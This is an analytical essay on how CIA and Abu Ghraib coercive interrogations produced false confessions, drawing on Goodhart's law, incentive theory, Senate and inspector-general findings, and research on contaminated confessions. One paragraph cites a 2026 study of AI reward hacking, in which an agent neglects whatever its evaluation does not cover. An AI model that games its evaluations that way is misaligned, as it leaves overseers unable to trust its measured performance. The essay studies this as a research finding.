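|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6.8 |
| Deal | 26 | 8.8 |
| Minimization | 31 | 9.0 |
| Both | 52 | 0.2 |

Either tactic alone raises the value, but using both removes almost all of it, even as the number of confessions keeps rising. The groups were small, so the difference between 8.8 and 9.0 is not meaningful. The fall to 0.2 is meaningful, because combining the tactics more than doubled the rate of false confessions. A manager who got good results from a little pressure could reasonably expect more pressure to work better, and the rising number of confessions would appear to confirm it.

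*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage at which a higher proxy score means a worse true result. Showing that the CIA reached this stage would require knowing the precision of its prisoners' claims at several levels of pressure.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Rewarding an interrogator for the number of claims he obtains can distort his work even if he is honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides his attention among several tasks, only some of which his employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes him work harder but also draws his attention away from the unmeasured ones.

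Suppose a collector is happy to work ten hours a day for a fixed salary and does not mind how he divides them between obtaining claims and checking them. Let the value of a day's work be the hours he spends obtaining claims multiplied by the hours he spends checking them, so that unchecked claims are worth nothing. On a fixed salary, he will follow an instruction to spend five hours on each task, which gives a value of 25. If his employer pays him even a small amount per claim, he will spend all his time obtaining claims, and the value will fall to zero even if he works twelve hours instead of ten.

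Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a case like this the best bonus is zero. They used the result to explain why people renovating their homes seldom pay builders extra for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily see whether the work is late but not whether the builder was careful. Similarly, the CIA's superiors could tell how fast answers arrived much more easily than whether they were true.

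When the unmeasured task is valuable but not essential, some bonus may still be worthwhile. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best rate is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more attention to the measured and unmeasured tasks. *C*₁₂ is how much harder attention to one task makes the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as attention to it increases. If *B*₁ is 2, *B*₂ is 3 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half, the employer should pay 0.5 for extra output worth 2. The bonus should be smaller when the two tasks compete more for attention.

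The model fits the unchecked interrogation notes at Abu Ghraib well, but it fits less well in two other respects. As far as anyone knows, the interrogators were on ordinary salaries, as the model recommends, so the distortion would have to come from their superiors' demands. Also, the worker in the model only neglects quality, whereas an interrogator who uses coercion makes the resulting claims less reliable. The model is therefore better at explaining why nobody checked the claims than why so many were false.

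Neglecting what an evaluation leaves out may do little damage by itself. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the same idea to AI systems and proved that an agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover, as long as it responds at least partly to the evaluation. For example, quality might have two equally important aspects, only one of which is measured, and each might grow with the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and to the real goal would then spend 80 percent of its effort on the measured aspect, when the best share is 50 percent, but total quality would fall by only about 5 percent. Their theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that people would be better off without the measure.

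### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They noted that these often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for error. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that height correlates with skill at basketball, but the tallest people are unlikely to be the best players. A CIA manager who ranked prisoners by their number of reports would have picked out talkative prisoners as well as knowledgeable ones. Any imperfect count has this problem, but it is a weak explanation for serious harm, because the prisoners at the top would still probably know more than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019)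 calls regressional failure the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for the expected error.

In extremal failure, a relationship that held under ordinary conditions fails under extreme ones. Under ordinary questioning, a prisoner who describes a plot probably knows something, because people who know nothing have little reason to invent one. Severe pressure gives them a reason, so the description becomes weaker evidence. The falling likelihood ratios in the student experiments fit this account, although nobody has measured those ratios under torture.

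Causal failure is a closer fit. It occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as a teacher does by altering students' grades. A prisoner's statements are normally a sign of knowledge because knowledge produces them. Pressure can also produce statements, but it adds nothing to what the prisoner knows. CIA headquarters made this mistake when it recommended more coercion for prisoners who had not answered, even though no subordinate was trying to game its figures.

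In adversarial failure, someone else with their own aims responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Collectors at Abu Ghraib who sent out unfinished documents to satisfy their commanders would be another example.

The prisoner is a second optimizer. He is trying to satisfy the questioner, whose satisfaction is a poor proxy for truth. He usually doesn't know how many reports headquarters wants and has no reason to care. When al-Libi put real names into his invented story, he made it more satisfying to his questioners, and only their satisfaction affected his treatment. A prisoner who wants to protect his friends can also satisfy the questioner with a false lead.

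Either process can occur without the other. Even if the Army had never counted documents, prisoners would still have had reason to say what their questioners expected. Commanders who wanted more documents could still have received padded ones even if every prisoner had been truthful. When both processes occur, an invented claim brings the prisoner relief and gives the collector another report, so neither of them has an immediate reason to expose it.

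The evidence is also better for the prisoners' part in this than for the interrogators'. Mohammed and al-Libi both admitted inventing stories to satisfy their questioners, but no interrogator is known to have said that he used coercion to increase his number of reports.

### Other explanations

Some of the abuse had nothing to do with reports. One Iraqi general told the assessment board that drunken military police had taken him and five other generals from their quarters and beaten them. The sergeant's summary of his account mentions no questions. Revenge or cruelty explains such a beating much better than a demand for intelligence does. But interrogators also stopped when they got an answer, as they did when Mohammed gave in and talked about Majid Khan, and revenge does not explain that.

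Fear of another attack is a more serious alternative explanation, because a frightened official might knowingly accept many false claims to get one true warning. In the 100-person example, that official would set the penalty for a false claim at 0.1 and choose strong pressure without mistaking the number of claims for the goal. Officials did fear another attack. The CIA Office of Inspector General described a recorded session in which someone threatened Abu Zubaydah with consequences if a child died in America and he had known something about it. But an official deliberately trading false claims for true warnings would want to find out quickly which warnings were true. The CIA investigated many leads but didn't track how often they were right, which is hard to reconcile with a careful trade.

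Political demand for more intelligence is part of the proxy explanation, because it is one way that pressure for numbers reaches collectors. According to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site, the number of two-person interrogation teams at Abu Ghraib nearly doubled after American forces captured Saddam Hussein in December 2003, and some soldiers said the sense of urgency had helped to loosen standards. Political demand for a particular conclusion is a rival explanation. If it were driving the interrogations, claims would cluster on one subject, and questioners would ease off once they had the answer they wanted. Al-Libi's account of the questions about Iraq fits this explanation better than the proxy one, because a story about any country would have added to a count of claims.

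Sincere belief explains much of the CIA's behaviour, including its turn to harsher methods against Abu Zubaydah. In Truthdig's *A Former Interrogator Speaks*, a man who interrogated prisoners in Iraq recalled his colleagues using abusive techniques daily in the name of ending the insurgency. Someone who sincerely trusts a method can still be guided by the number of reports it produces, because they will take a rising number as confirmation that it works. Manheim described managers who forget that a measure is only an approximation and start treating it as the goal.

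The two motives predict different choices about whom to press. A collector who wants a high count would return to the prisoners who talk, while one who believes that prisoners are hiding things would concentrate on those who don't. CIA headquarters did the latter. There are signs of both at Abu Ghraib. The sergeant said that interrogators repeatedly questioned prisoners who could answer priority questions, while others waited for months. The sergeant also described reports that recommended holding a prisoner because he had "told the same story seven times but is lying". Returning to well-informed prisoners also makes sense when there aren't enough interrogators, so the repeated questioning is only weak evidence that a count influenced the choice.

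Inexperience may explain as much of what happened at Abu Ghraib as any of these motives. The sergeant described young reservists who started work the day after they arrived, had almost no supervision and turned to harsh approaches because they did not know what else to do. Their superiors sometimes put other concerns ahead of output. Monath told The Christian Science Monitor that in November 2003 intelligence leaders began to restrict night interrogations after realising that poor supervision had made abuse possible.

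Personnel files could show whether commanders graded interrogators on their number of reports. A rush of thin reports just before each commander's briefing would suggest that interrogators were trying to raise that number. The best evidence would be a comparison of two units that held similar prisoners and had equal reason to fear an attack, one judged on the number of reports and the other on their accuracy. If the unit judged on accuracy used less coercion, rewarding the number of reports was probably a cause. If both used the same amount, fear, belief or inexperience would be enough to explain the coercion, although rewarding the number of reports could still have encouraged interrogators to pass on false claims.

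## How evidence of error was lost

CIA officers noticed many of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's false claims. On 3 April 2003, less than two weeks after the agency stopped coercing him, an interagency committee on terrorism titled its assessment of his reports "Precious Truths, Surrounded by a Bodyguard of Lies". But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, such doubts seldom changed what headquarters asked for, how the agency judged its methods or what it told the White House.

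### Silence as proof of withholding

The CIA's analysts often had to guess what a prisoner "should know", and headquarters took his failure to answer as a sign he was holding back. The head of the group that ran the detention programme told the inspector general in February 2003 that analysts had built "models" of al-Qaida. The questions they sent to interrogators drew on intercepts and other intelligence that was often incomplete or wrong. One interrogator said headquarters' idea of what a prisoner should know had been flawed in every case so far.

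A prisoner's honest "I don't know" could have corrected these models, but it counted against him. In August 2002, Abu Zubaydah's interrogators thought he was cooperating and wanted to stop using the techniques. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, headquarters believed he was still withholding information and pressed the team hard to continue. Senior officials ordered another session of the harshest technique, and headquarters accepted that he needed no more only after officers had watched the session and reported back.

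Silence is normally some evidence of ignorance, because a prisoner who knows nothing is more likely to stay silent than one who knows something. Suppose, with invented figures, that headquarters is 80 percent sure a prisoner knows of a plot, and that an informed prisoner would stay silent through a round of questioning 60 percent of the time and an ignorant one 95 percent of the time. After three silent rounds, headquarters should be about 50 percent sure, and after five, about 29 percent.

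An analyst might reply that al-Qaida trained its members to resist, so silence points to knowledge. That is possible, but then talking has to point the other way. The probability that a prisoner knows something, before a round of questioning, must equal the average of the probabilities the analyst would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(knows) = P(silent) × P(knows, if silent) + P(talks) × P(knows, if he talks)

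If the analyst's suspicion starts at 80 percent, he expects the prisoner to stay silent half the time, and silence would raise his suspicion to 90 percent, then hearing the prisoner talk must lower it to 70 percent. It would be inconsistent for him to grow more suspicious whatever the prisoner does, but CIA officers came close to doing that with Mohammed.

| What Mohammed did in 2003 | How CIA officers responded |
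|---|---|
| Described a plot against Heathrow Airport (12 March) | Took it as an attempt to avoid talking about plots inside the United States |
| Denied that al-Qaida had plans for attacks inside the United States (13 March) | Increased the coercion |
| Said he had made up stories about Jaffar al-Tayyar (19 March) | Told him they only wanted to hear about the next attack |
| Lied about details (22 March) | Suggested he was provoking harsher treatment as a way of resisting |
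| Said he had forgotten a man linked to another plot (19 April) | Worried that he was still not cooperating fully |

In the 22 March cable, officers suggested that he might be trying to create doubt about whether he knew of any planned attacks. On that theory, signs that he knew nothing counted as evidence that he was hiding something.

The same reasoning led the CIA to treat an invented plot as real for months in 2004. A CIA source had reported that al-Qaida would attack before that year's presidential election and implicated Janat Gul. In March, a former head of the agency's bin Laden unit called the source's information "vague" and worthless as a basis for action. The CIA nevertheless took custody of Gul in July and coerced him until he hallucinated.

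On 19 August Gul's interrogators wrote that they did not believe he was withholding information about an imminent threat. Two days later headquarters replied that he "is believed" to have such information, and the interrogators resumed the coercion. On 25 August they pointed out that much of what linked him to al-Qaida came from a single source, but headquarters still wanted answers about the election plot. In October the source admitted that he had made it up.

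The CIA told the White House that it needed the techniques to get threat information from Gul. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA later argued that it had needed them to make him deny the threat, which discredited the source who had reported it. If both a confirmation and a denial count as successes, no answer can show that the method failed.

Headquarters was sometimes right to be suspicious. Mohammed did not disclose important information about a planned attack in Karachi until the end of April 2003, when his questioners showed him photographs of two associates whom Pakistan had just captured. Officers in the bin Laden unit wrote that his omission might have cost American lives if the Pakistani authorities had not followed up unrelated criminal leads. In its 2013 response to the committee, the CIA also argued that its officers had refrained from coercion on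 multiple occasions because they judged that a prisoner was already cooperating. But if interrogators assume that every prisoner who offers no information is lying, they will treat those who know nothing as liars too.

### Grading their own work

The two contract psychologists who had drawn up the list of techniques used them on some of the CIA's most important prisoners and then helped to assess whether the techniques had worked. They also judged whether prisoners, including some they were interrogating themselves, were mentally fit to undergo more of the techniques. In 2005 they formed a company to do this work, and the CIA soon handed over almost the whole programme to contractors. The company had received $81 million by the time the agency ended its contract in 2009.

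Because the CIA had no figures for accuracy, it relied heavily on whether a prisoner seemed "compliant", meaning he had stopped resisting. In November 2002, after two sessions of the harshest technique, the psychologists interrogating Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri judged him compliant. The CIA then moved him, and officers came to believe he was withholding information. After more coercion, the agency declared him compliant again. The CIA Office of Inspector General found it difficult to say why he had become more willing to talk, because several interrogators had used many techniques on him in a short time.

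A judgement of this kind can rarely count against the method. If the prisoner gives in, the technique has worked, and if he doesn't, he seems to need more of it. In March 2003 a CIA official wrote in an email about Mohammed's treatment that most of the evidence of progress was that he seemed to be weakening, not intelligence anyone could act on. The official added that "we don't seem to study the question as we go".

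The conflict of interest that the CIA admitted in 2013 arose because the company's contract called on the psychologists to evaluate their own techniques. The agency pointed out that it had tried to limit their role early in 2003, when headquarters barred contractors from writing a prisoner's official psychological assessment. That rule dealt with whether a prisoner was fit for interrogation, so the psychologists could still judge whether the interrogation had worked, and the later contract paid them to do so.

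The money does not prove that they were dishonest. They had used the techniques for years before they formed the company, and people who sincerely believe in a method also tend to see it working. They did not always push for more coercion, and were part of the team that wanted to stop using it on Abu Zubaydah. But when they declared him compliant, they were also judging that their own method had worked.

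### Reviews that could not find failure

An independent evaluation might have corrected for this bias. In May 2004 the inspector general recommended that the CIA study the effectiveness of its techniques within 90 days. Over the next year and a half the agency produced three assessments, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described in detail.

| Reviewer | Evidence | Conclusion | What the reviewer could not establish |
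|---|---|---|---|
| Two senior CIA officers, May 2004 | Briefings by programme staff, a discussion with three of its managers, nine documents | The programme was a success | Whether any of the techniques worked |
| First outside reviewer, September 2005 | Briefings and papers from programme staff | The programme was a great success | Whether the techniques were responsible |
| Second outside reviewer, September 2005 | Staff opinions of the intelligence | There was "no objective way" to measure effectiveness | Whether other methods would have obtained the same information |

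The two CIA officers came from outside the agency's Counterterrorism Center, which ran the programme, but one of their nine documents was an article by the contract psychologists. The officers thought that measuring the effect of each technique would break federal rules on human experiments. They also recommended that law enforcement officers take over the interrogations, so they were not simply defending the programme.

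The inspector general, John Helgerson, told the CIA's director in January 2005 that this was not the independent review he had asked for. He wrote that he had wanted a careful look at what the agency had already done, not "guinea pig research on human beings". He thought the agency kept getting into trouble over interrogation because "we do not document and learn from our experience".

The CIA ruled out such a study in its December 2004 memo, but in March 2005 its staff wrote in talking points that one was "much needed" and recommended that nationally respected figures lead it. Two outsiders then took on the work. The first admitted that he relied heavily on what the Counterterrorism Center's staff chose to give him and that he lacked the expertise to judge interrogation techniques.

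The agency could have tried to estimate how many of its prisoners' claims were true, even though the second outsider was right that nobody could know what a prisoner would have said under different treatment. Suppose that checkers had drawn 200 reports at random, taken one claim from each, and found that 90 were true, 40 were false and 70 were impossible to settle. The share of true claims in the sample would be between 45 and 80 percent, depending on the unsettled claims. Sampling error would widen that range by about seven points at each end, but the result would still have shown managers that at least a substantial minority of the claims were false.

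The committee found no sign that any reviewer had checked basic facts, such as whether the CIA had obtained a piece of intelligence before or after it used the techniques. The CIA agreed in 2013 that the reviews "fell well short" of a systematic, independent assessment, but maintained that it had mostly judged the value of the information accurately.

Officials also resisted the one independent review they had. In early 2004 the CIA's general counsel read a draft of the inspector general's report and called it "imbalanced and inaccurate". The deputy director for operations wrote that it should have concluded that the agency's efforts had thwarted attacks and saved lives. In July 2005 the CIA director asked the inspector general to finish his current reviews before starting new ones. The CIA later replied that these disputes had not stopped the inspector general from doing his job. But according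 to the Senate committee, CIA staff had given his office inaccurate information about the programme's effectiveness, some of which appeared in the final report and has not been corrected.

### When prisoners vouch for one another

The CIA could test individual claims by checking them against what other prisoners said. The CIA Office of Inspector General cited the example of Mustafa al-Hawsawi, an al-Qaida financier captured with Mohammed. Al-Hawsawi gave the agency its first information about another participant in the September 11 plot, and questioners used it to get further details from Mohammed.

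This kind of check works when each man speaks from his own knowledge. Suppose a claim starts with a 20 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each of two prisoners' statements has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the statements are independent, the ratios multiply:

¼ × 3 × 3 = 9/4

Those odds are a probability of 69 percent. Suppose instead that the questioner has told the second man the first man's story and is pressing him to confirm it. If he would agree as often when the story is false as when it is true, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. The file would contain two matching statements in either case, so an analyst would have to know how the questioner had asked to tell the two cases apart.

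The Montana story shows how two prisoners can seem to agree on something that neither of them originally said. A CIA officer misread Majid Khan's account, and Mohammed, under threat, agreed with the mistake. Anyone who relied on the officer's misreading would have thought Mohammed was confirming what Khan had said.

Claims about an alleged plan to smuggle explosives into the United States had a similar problem. On 24 March 2003, after staff confronted Mohammed with reports from Khan and from a man in FBI custody, he said that a Pakistani businessman had agreed to smuggle the explosives. But according to one CIA cable, his interrogators had raised the subject. Both other men supposedly involved denied any agreement. A former head of the bin Laden unit wondered in an email why anyone would smuggle in explosives that were easy to get in America, and found the story "damn odd".

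CIA staff repeatedly judged that confronting a prisoner with evidence was the best way to get information, and it can catch him in a lie, but it also makes his later confirmation less useful as a check. One officer complained that Mohammed admitted details only "when he knows we know them from someone else". If she was right, he mostly admitted what he thought the agency already believed.

Even prisoners who never hear each other's stories can share a source of error. In August 2004 a CIA lawyer sent the Department of Justice short biographies of four suspects and linked all of them to reports of the supposed election plot. Much of this evidence came from the same source who had named Gul, though it could have looked as if it came from four separate sources. The CIA coerced another prisoner, Sharif al-Masri, because he did not provide information about the plot. After about a week his interrogators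 reported that he had been willing to cooperate when he arrived.

Sometimes the CIA already had good independent evidence. In early 2004, headquarters approved coercing a new prisoner, partly because his answers might reveal inconsistencies in another man's story. After about a day of coercion, headquarters confirmed that both men had been CIA sources. Before their capture, they had tried several times to tell the agency what they were doing, but nobody translated their messages until after the coercion.

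Other claims led to arrests even though no independent evidence supported them. Mohammed made up a story about a protector of his children, which led the CIA to detain two brothers, Sayed Habib and Shaistah Habibullah Khan. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agency had linked two of its prisoners to al-Qaida solely because of information another prisoner fabricated under coercion.

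### Facts that came from the questioner

DNA testing has made it possible to study this problem in police work by proving that some people who confessed were innocent. In *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), law professor Brandon Garrett examined the cases of 40 such people. He obtained records of what 38 of them had supposedly told the police, and 36 of these confessions included specific, accurate details of the crime. Because the suspects had not been there, Garrett concluded that the police had probably disclosed the details to them, perhaps unintentionally, which he called contamination. In *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015), he found such details in 24 of 26 more recent cases.

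The best test of a confession is usually whether it includes details that only the culprit would know. Contamination, in which police reveal those details to the suspect, greatly weakens this test. Suppose that 80 percent of guilty suspects would mention a particular hidden detail, and that 1 percent of innocent suspects would guess it. The detail then has a likelihood ratio of 80. But if there is a 10 percent chance that police revealed the detail, and 80 percent of innocent suspects who heard it would repeat it, then about 9 percent of innocent suspects would mention it, and the ratio falls to 9. If the chance of a leak is 50 percent, the ratio falls to 2.

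Garrett studied people whom courts had convicted. A false confession that gets the crime wrong is more likely to be discredited before trial, so his figures do not show that nearly all false confessions contain accurate details. His cases are better evidence that courts often fail to detect contamination. Intelligence agencies are even less likely to detect it, because they seldom have anything as decisive as a DNA test.

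A confession can also change how people interpret evidence that should be independent of it. In an experiment published in 2009, Lisa Hasel and Saul Kassin staged a theft in front of participants, then asked them to pick the thief from a line-up. The thief was not in it. Two days later, the researchers told some participants that a person they had not chosen had confessed. Of those who had picked somebody else, 61 percent changed their answer. Of those who had correctly picked nobody, half chose the supposed confessor after learning who he was.

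If a court later heard both the confession and the new identification, they would look like two separate pieces of evidence. In *Confessions That Corrupt* (2012), Kassin and two colleagues looked for the same pattern in real cases. Among people cleared by DNA, those who had falsely confessed were more likely than those misidentified by eyewitnesses to have faced other kinds of faulty evidence. In cases with several errors, the confession had usually come first. This order does not prove that the confession caused the later errors, since police with a weak case might both press harder for a confession and accept poorer evidence. But the experiment shows that a confession can have this effect.

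Kassin also argued in *Why Confessions Trump Innocence* (2012) that police often stop investigating once they have a confession. Sometimes even strong evidence of innocence makes no difference. Jeffrey Deskovic, a teenager in New York State, confessed to a rape and murder, and a DNA test before his trial showed that the semen was not his. Prosecutors suggested that it came from consensual sex between the victim and someone else. The jury convicted him, and he spent about 16 years in prison before the DNA led to the real killer.

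A confession can end an inquiry, but Mohammed's inventions usually led to more questioning. Even then, his interrogators often assumed the story was true and asked for more of it. When the prosecutors in Deskovic's case and the officials who dealt with Gul met contrary evidence, both groups found an explanation that let them keep their original view.

### Objections that stayed off the record

Many CIA staff objected to what they saw. On 14 March 2003 the deputy chief of the interrogation programme wrote that the harshest technique had "proven ineffective" against Mohammed and might have made him less cooperative. The agency kept using it for another ten days. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that managers regularly overrode objections from interrogators, psychologists and medical staff, and that supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing.

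A senior interrogator told the inspector general that the sites and headquarters argued by telephone, while the cables made everything look "all rosy". During Mohammed's interrogation, the officer in charge of the site was worried about the legal implications, so he allowed the medical officer to report to the agency's medical office only through official cables. Someone at headquarters who read only the cables could therefore have believed that the people in the room agreed with each other.

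Recordings might have settled some of these disagreements. The CIA had videotaped the interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and al-Nashiri, and the inspector general's staff had reviewed 92 tapes. The agency destroyed the tapes in 2005. Two years later, Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, told the Senate committee that the cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". His claim is hard to accept if staff were keeping their disagreements out of the cables. Without a recording, it is also much harder to find out whether a fact came from the prisoner or from his questioner.

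Secrecy also kept useful context from analysts. The Counterterrorism Center's representative to the FBI said that restrictions on interrogation records kept him from explaining how credible the resulting reports were. The deputy chief of the center's al-Qaida department said that limited access to operational cables had affected what analysts knew. The CIA had good reasons to protect the details of a secret programme, but because of the restrictions, some of the people who had to judge a claim did not know how the agency had obtained it.

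### Corrections that came late

Mohammed himself withdrew many of his claims, though sometimes only after months.

| Claim | Date | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Tayyar and Jose Padilla, an American, were plotting together | 9 March 2003 | Said on 23 April 2003 that he had felt pressure to produce information |
| Al-Tayyar was involved in the Heathrow plot, and prospective pilots had instructions to attend flight schools | 12 March 2003 | By July 2004 |
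| Al-Tayyar had a role in Khan's plan to attack petrol stations | 18 March 2003 | 19 March 2003 |
| Abu Issa al-Britani had gone to Montana to recruit converts | 22 March 2003 | June 2003 |

Mohammed had little reason to correct himself while the coercion continued, since admitting a lie could bring the same treatment as telling one. His admission on 19 March only brought more pressure to describe the next attack. Around that time, one of the contract psychologists remarked that he had never seen anyone resist like Mohammed.

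The committee found no CIA records that judged Mohammed's retractions about Heathrow to be false, and officers thought they were credible. He could still have withdrawn accurate information to protect someone. Two other prisoners had also described a plot against the airport, so he had probably not invented all of it. But in November 2007 the agency listed the Heathrow plot in a briefing for President Bush as one it had discovered through the techniques, although Mohammed had partly retracted his information more than three years earlier.

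Khan's correction took even longer. The CIA took him from foreign custody in 2003 and then coerced him. In June 2006 an officer reported that Khan said he had made up much of his early information to stop what he called torture. By then his questioners had had three years to use those statements to test other prisoners. The agency did recall some claims, including Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi's about Iraq, but it did not reissue those reports until almost a year after the invasion.

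### Mistakes that cost the collector little

In January 2004 the CIA flew Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen, to a secret prison because officers in its bin Laden unit believed he had information about terrorists. Staff there reported that he seemed bewildered and insisted they had the wrong man. Officers at the prison and in the group that ran the detention programme doubted his links to terrorists, but the bin Laden unit still considered him a threat. The agency released him only after the National Security Council settled the dispute. It gave him 14,500 euros and directions to a false border crossing.

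The inspector general concluded in 2007 that the CIA had lacked an adequate basis for detaining al-Masri. The CIA's director took no action against the officer who had argued for the detention. The director told Congress that he preferred "mistakes that over connect the dots against those that under connect them". The agency added that the same staff had faced sharp criticism for failing to connect the dots before the September 11 attacks.

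A preference of this kind can be reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real one, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is better when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If ignoring a real threat is 99 times as harmful as acting on a false one, it makes sense to act whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 1 percent. But an official who is blamed for missed threats and bears none of the harm from acting on false ones will behave as if that harm were zero, and will act on almost any reported threat.

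Anyone who acts on weak evidence should expect to be wrong often, and so needs to correct mistakes quickly. The CIA was slow to do this. It disputed the Senate committee's count of 26 wrongful detentions, but conceded in 2013 that it had resolved only three of those cases in under 31 days and that most had taken three to six months.

The committee also thought the CIA had rarely held anyone responsible. The agency replied that between 2003 and 2012 it had formally reviewed the conduct of 30 people and penalised 16 of them. It mentioned penalties for unauthorised techniques and wrongful detentions, but none for passing on a prisoner's false claim.

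## Whether coercion also produced true and useful information

A record full of fabrications can still contain useful facts. The CIA has long maintained that its programme produced such facts and that they saved lives. The Senate committee concluded that coercion was not an effective way to get accurate information. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "worked" to make at least four different claims.

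### Four meanings of "it worked"

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information was true | Support from a source independent of the prisoner and the questioner |
| It was new | A dated record of what the agency already had |
| Other methods would not have obtained it | A comparison with similar prisoners questioned in another way |
| It was worth the false claims and other costs | A count of the false claims, the work they caused and the wider damage |

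As an invented example, suppose a coerced prisoner makes 12 true claims, 8 of them new to the agency. If ordinary questioning would have obtained 6 of those 8, coercion added 2. If coercion also added 30 false claims, and each did a tenth as much harm as a new fact did good, the false claims would cancel the benefit of 3 new facts and leave the agency worse off. An official could still truthfully report that the prisoner had supplied 8 new facts.

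It is easy to show that torture sometimes produces true statements. *Forum on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) Report* (McAllister, Kirshner and colleagues, 2015) collects four scholars' views of the dispute. One of them, the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, pointed to the case of William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut. Kidnappers seized Buckley in 1984, tortured him, and eventually got valuable information about the agency's operations.

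### The twenty successes the CIA cited

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined 20 of the successes that the CIA had most often and prominently credited to its techniques, and found all 20 claims "wrong in fundamental respects". In some cases, the committee found no connection between the success and anything a prisoner had said during or after coercion. In the rest, the prisoner had either confirmed what American agencies already knew from other sources or supplied the information before the coercion began. These objections mostly concern whether the information was new and whether coercion produced it, and the information could have been true in every case.

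The CIA reviewed the same 20 examples in 2013 and graded its own past statements about them.

| The CIA's verdict on what it had said | Examples |
|---|---|
| Consistently accurate | 11 |
| Imprecise in a single, isolated statement | 4 |
| Imprecise or mistaken, without affecting the main point | 4 |
| Wrong on several occasions about the effect on a plot | 1 |

The worst of the errors appeared in a 2006 speech by President Bush. The CIA had said that information from prisoners "helped stop a planned attack on the US Consulate in Karachi". It should have said that the information revealed continuing plots against Americans in the city, and that the consulate took further precautions as a result.

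The agency therefore admitted some error in nine of the 20 examples but maintained that all 20 supported its overall case. It was also defending a weaker claim than the one the committee had attacked. The CIA had told the White House and Congress that the techniques were necessary to get "otherwise unavailable" intelligence. In 2013 it argued that its interrogations had produced unique intelligence, but said it was not implying that the techniques were the only way to get it. Unique intelligence from a prisoner who talked without coercion would support the 2013 claim but not the earlier one.

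The CIA also objected to the committee's selection of examples. It said the committee had included some statements that the agency had made only once, while leaving out examples cited seven times in the same documents.

### The capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh

One of the 20 successes was the capture of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, who helped plan the September 11 attacks. He and other al-Qaida members were caught in raids on safe houses in Karachi on 10 and 11 September 2002, about five weeks after the CIA began using the "enhanced" techniques on Abu Zubaydah. The question is whether Abu Zubaydah's answers led to the raids.

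The committee's Democratic majority wrote that there was "no indication in CIA records" that Abu Zubaydah had provided information on bin al-Shibh's whereabouts. The Republicans replied in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014) that Abu Zubaydah had identified bin al-Shibh in photographs four times and had placed him in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in November and December 2001. He had also said enough for his interrogators to conclude that bin al-Shibh had later been with Khalid Sheikh Mohammed in Karachi. The Republicans argued that intelligence Abu Zubaydah gave after "aggressive" interrogation in April and August 2002 helped lead to the raids, and that the arrests also broke up a plot to bomb Karachi hotels popular with American and German guests.

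The CIA maintained that this example, like the other 19, supported its overall case. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the information without the techniques.

The Republicans were right that the majority's sentence was too absolute, since saying that a man had been in Kandahar in 2001 and in Karachi afterwards does give information about his whereabouts. But Karachi had around ten million people, and officers need an address to carry out a raid. A photograph can help them recognise a man they have caught without necessarily helping them find him. Crediting Abu Zubaydah with the capture would require records showing that his answers led officers to those particular houses.

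The Republicans counted Abu Zubaydah's April interrogation as aggressive, but whatever he revealed then can't be evidence for techniques the CIA did not start using until August. The cable they cited for August is dated the 4th, the day questioning resumed after a 47-day break. The useful information may have come in April, which would make the capture a success for the earlier questioning, or on 4 August, at the very start of the coercion.

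### When a prisoner confirms what is already known

Austin Long, another contributor to the forum, thought the committee had misunderstood how interrogation works. An interrogator who knows nothing about a subject can't tell a true answer from an invented one, whatever method he uses. The committee had dismissed a prisoner's information because the CIA already had related intelligence. Long argued that this was a mistake, because the agency needed that intelligence to check what the prisoner said.

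Long described an Iraqi farmer he had interviewed in 2007, whom American forces had detained four times. The farmer said that a neighbour with a grudge over land denounced him to each new American unit. His story was only plausible until Long checked the detention records, which showed that his latest arrest was for allegedly firing a mortar at an American base on a day when he was already in American custody.

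Long's best example from the CIA programme concerns Hambali, the Indonesian militant leader. Majid Khan had said that Mohammed sent him to deliver money to a man called Zubair. In March 2003, Mohammed's questioners told him they had captured Khan and had "stacks and stacks of emails", and he admitted the money was for Hambali. The CIA already suspected a link between Zubair and Hambali. In May, someone using a phone number connected to Zubair contacted a source the CIA was developing, and Long thought Mohammed's confirmation had helped officers see the importance of the call.

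Confirmation like this can be valuable because it may be enough to make a lead a top priority. The committee was too quick to treat corroboration as worthless.

But the emails may have done more than the coercion to get the answer. Long himself described Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War who convinced captured Allied airmen that he already knew everything about their units. He was friendly to them, and they filled in the gaps in his knowledge without any torture.

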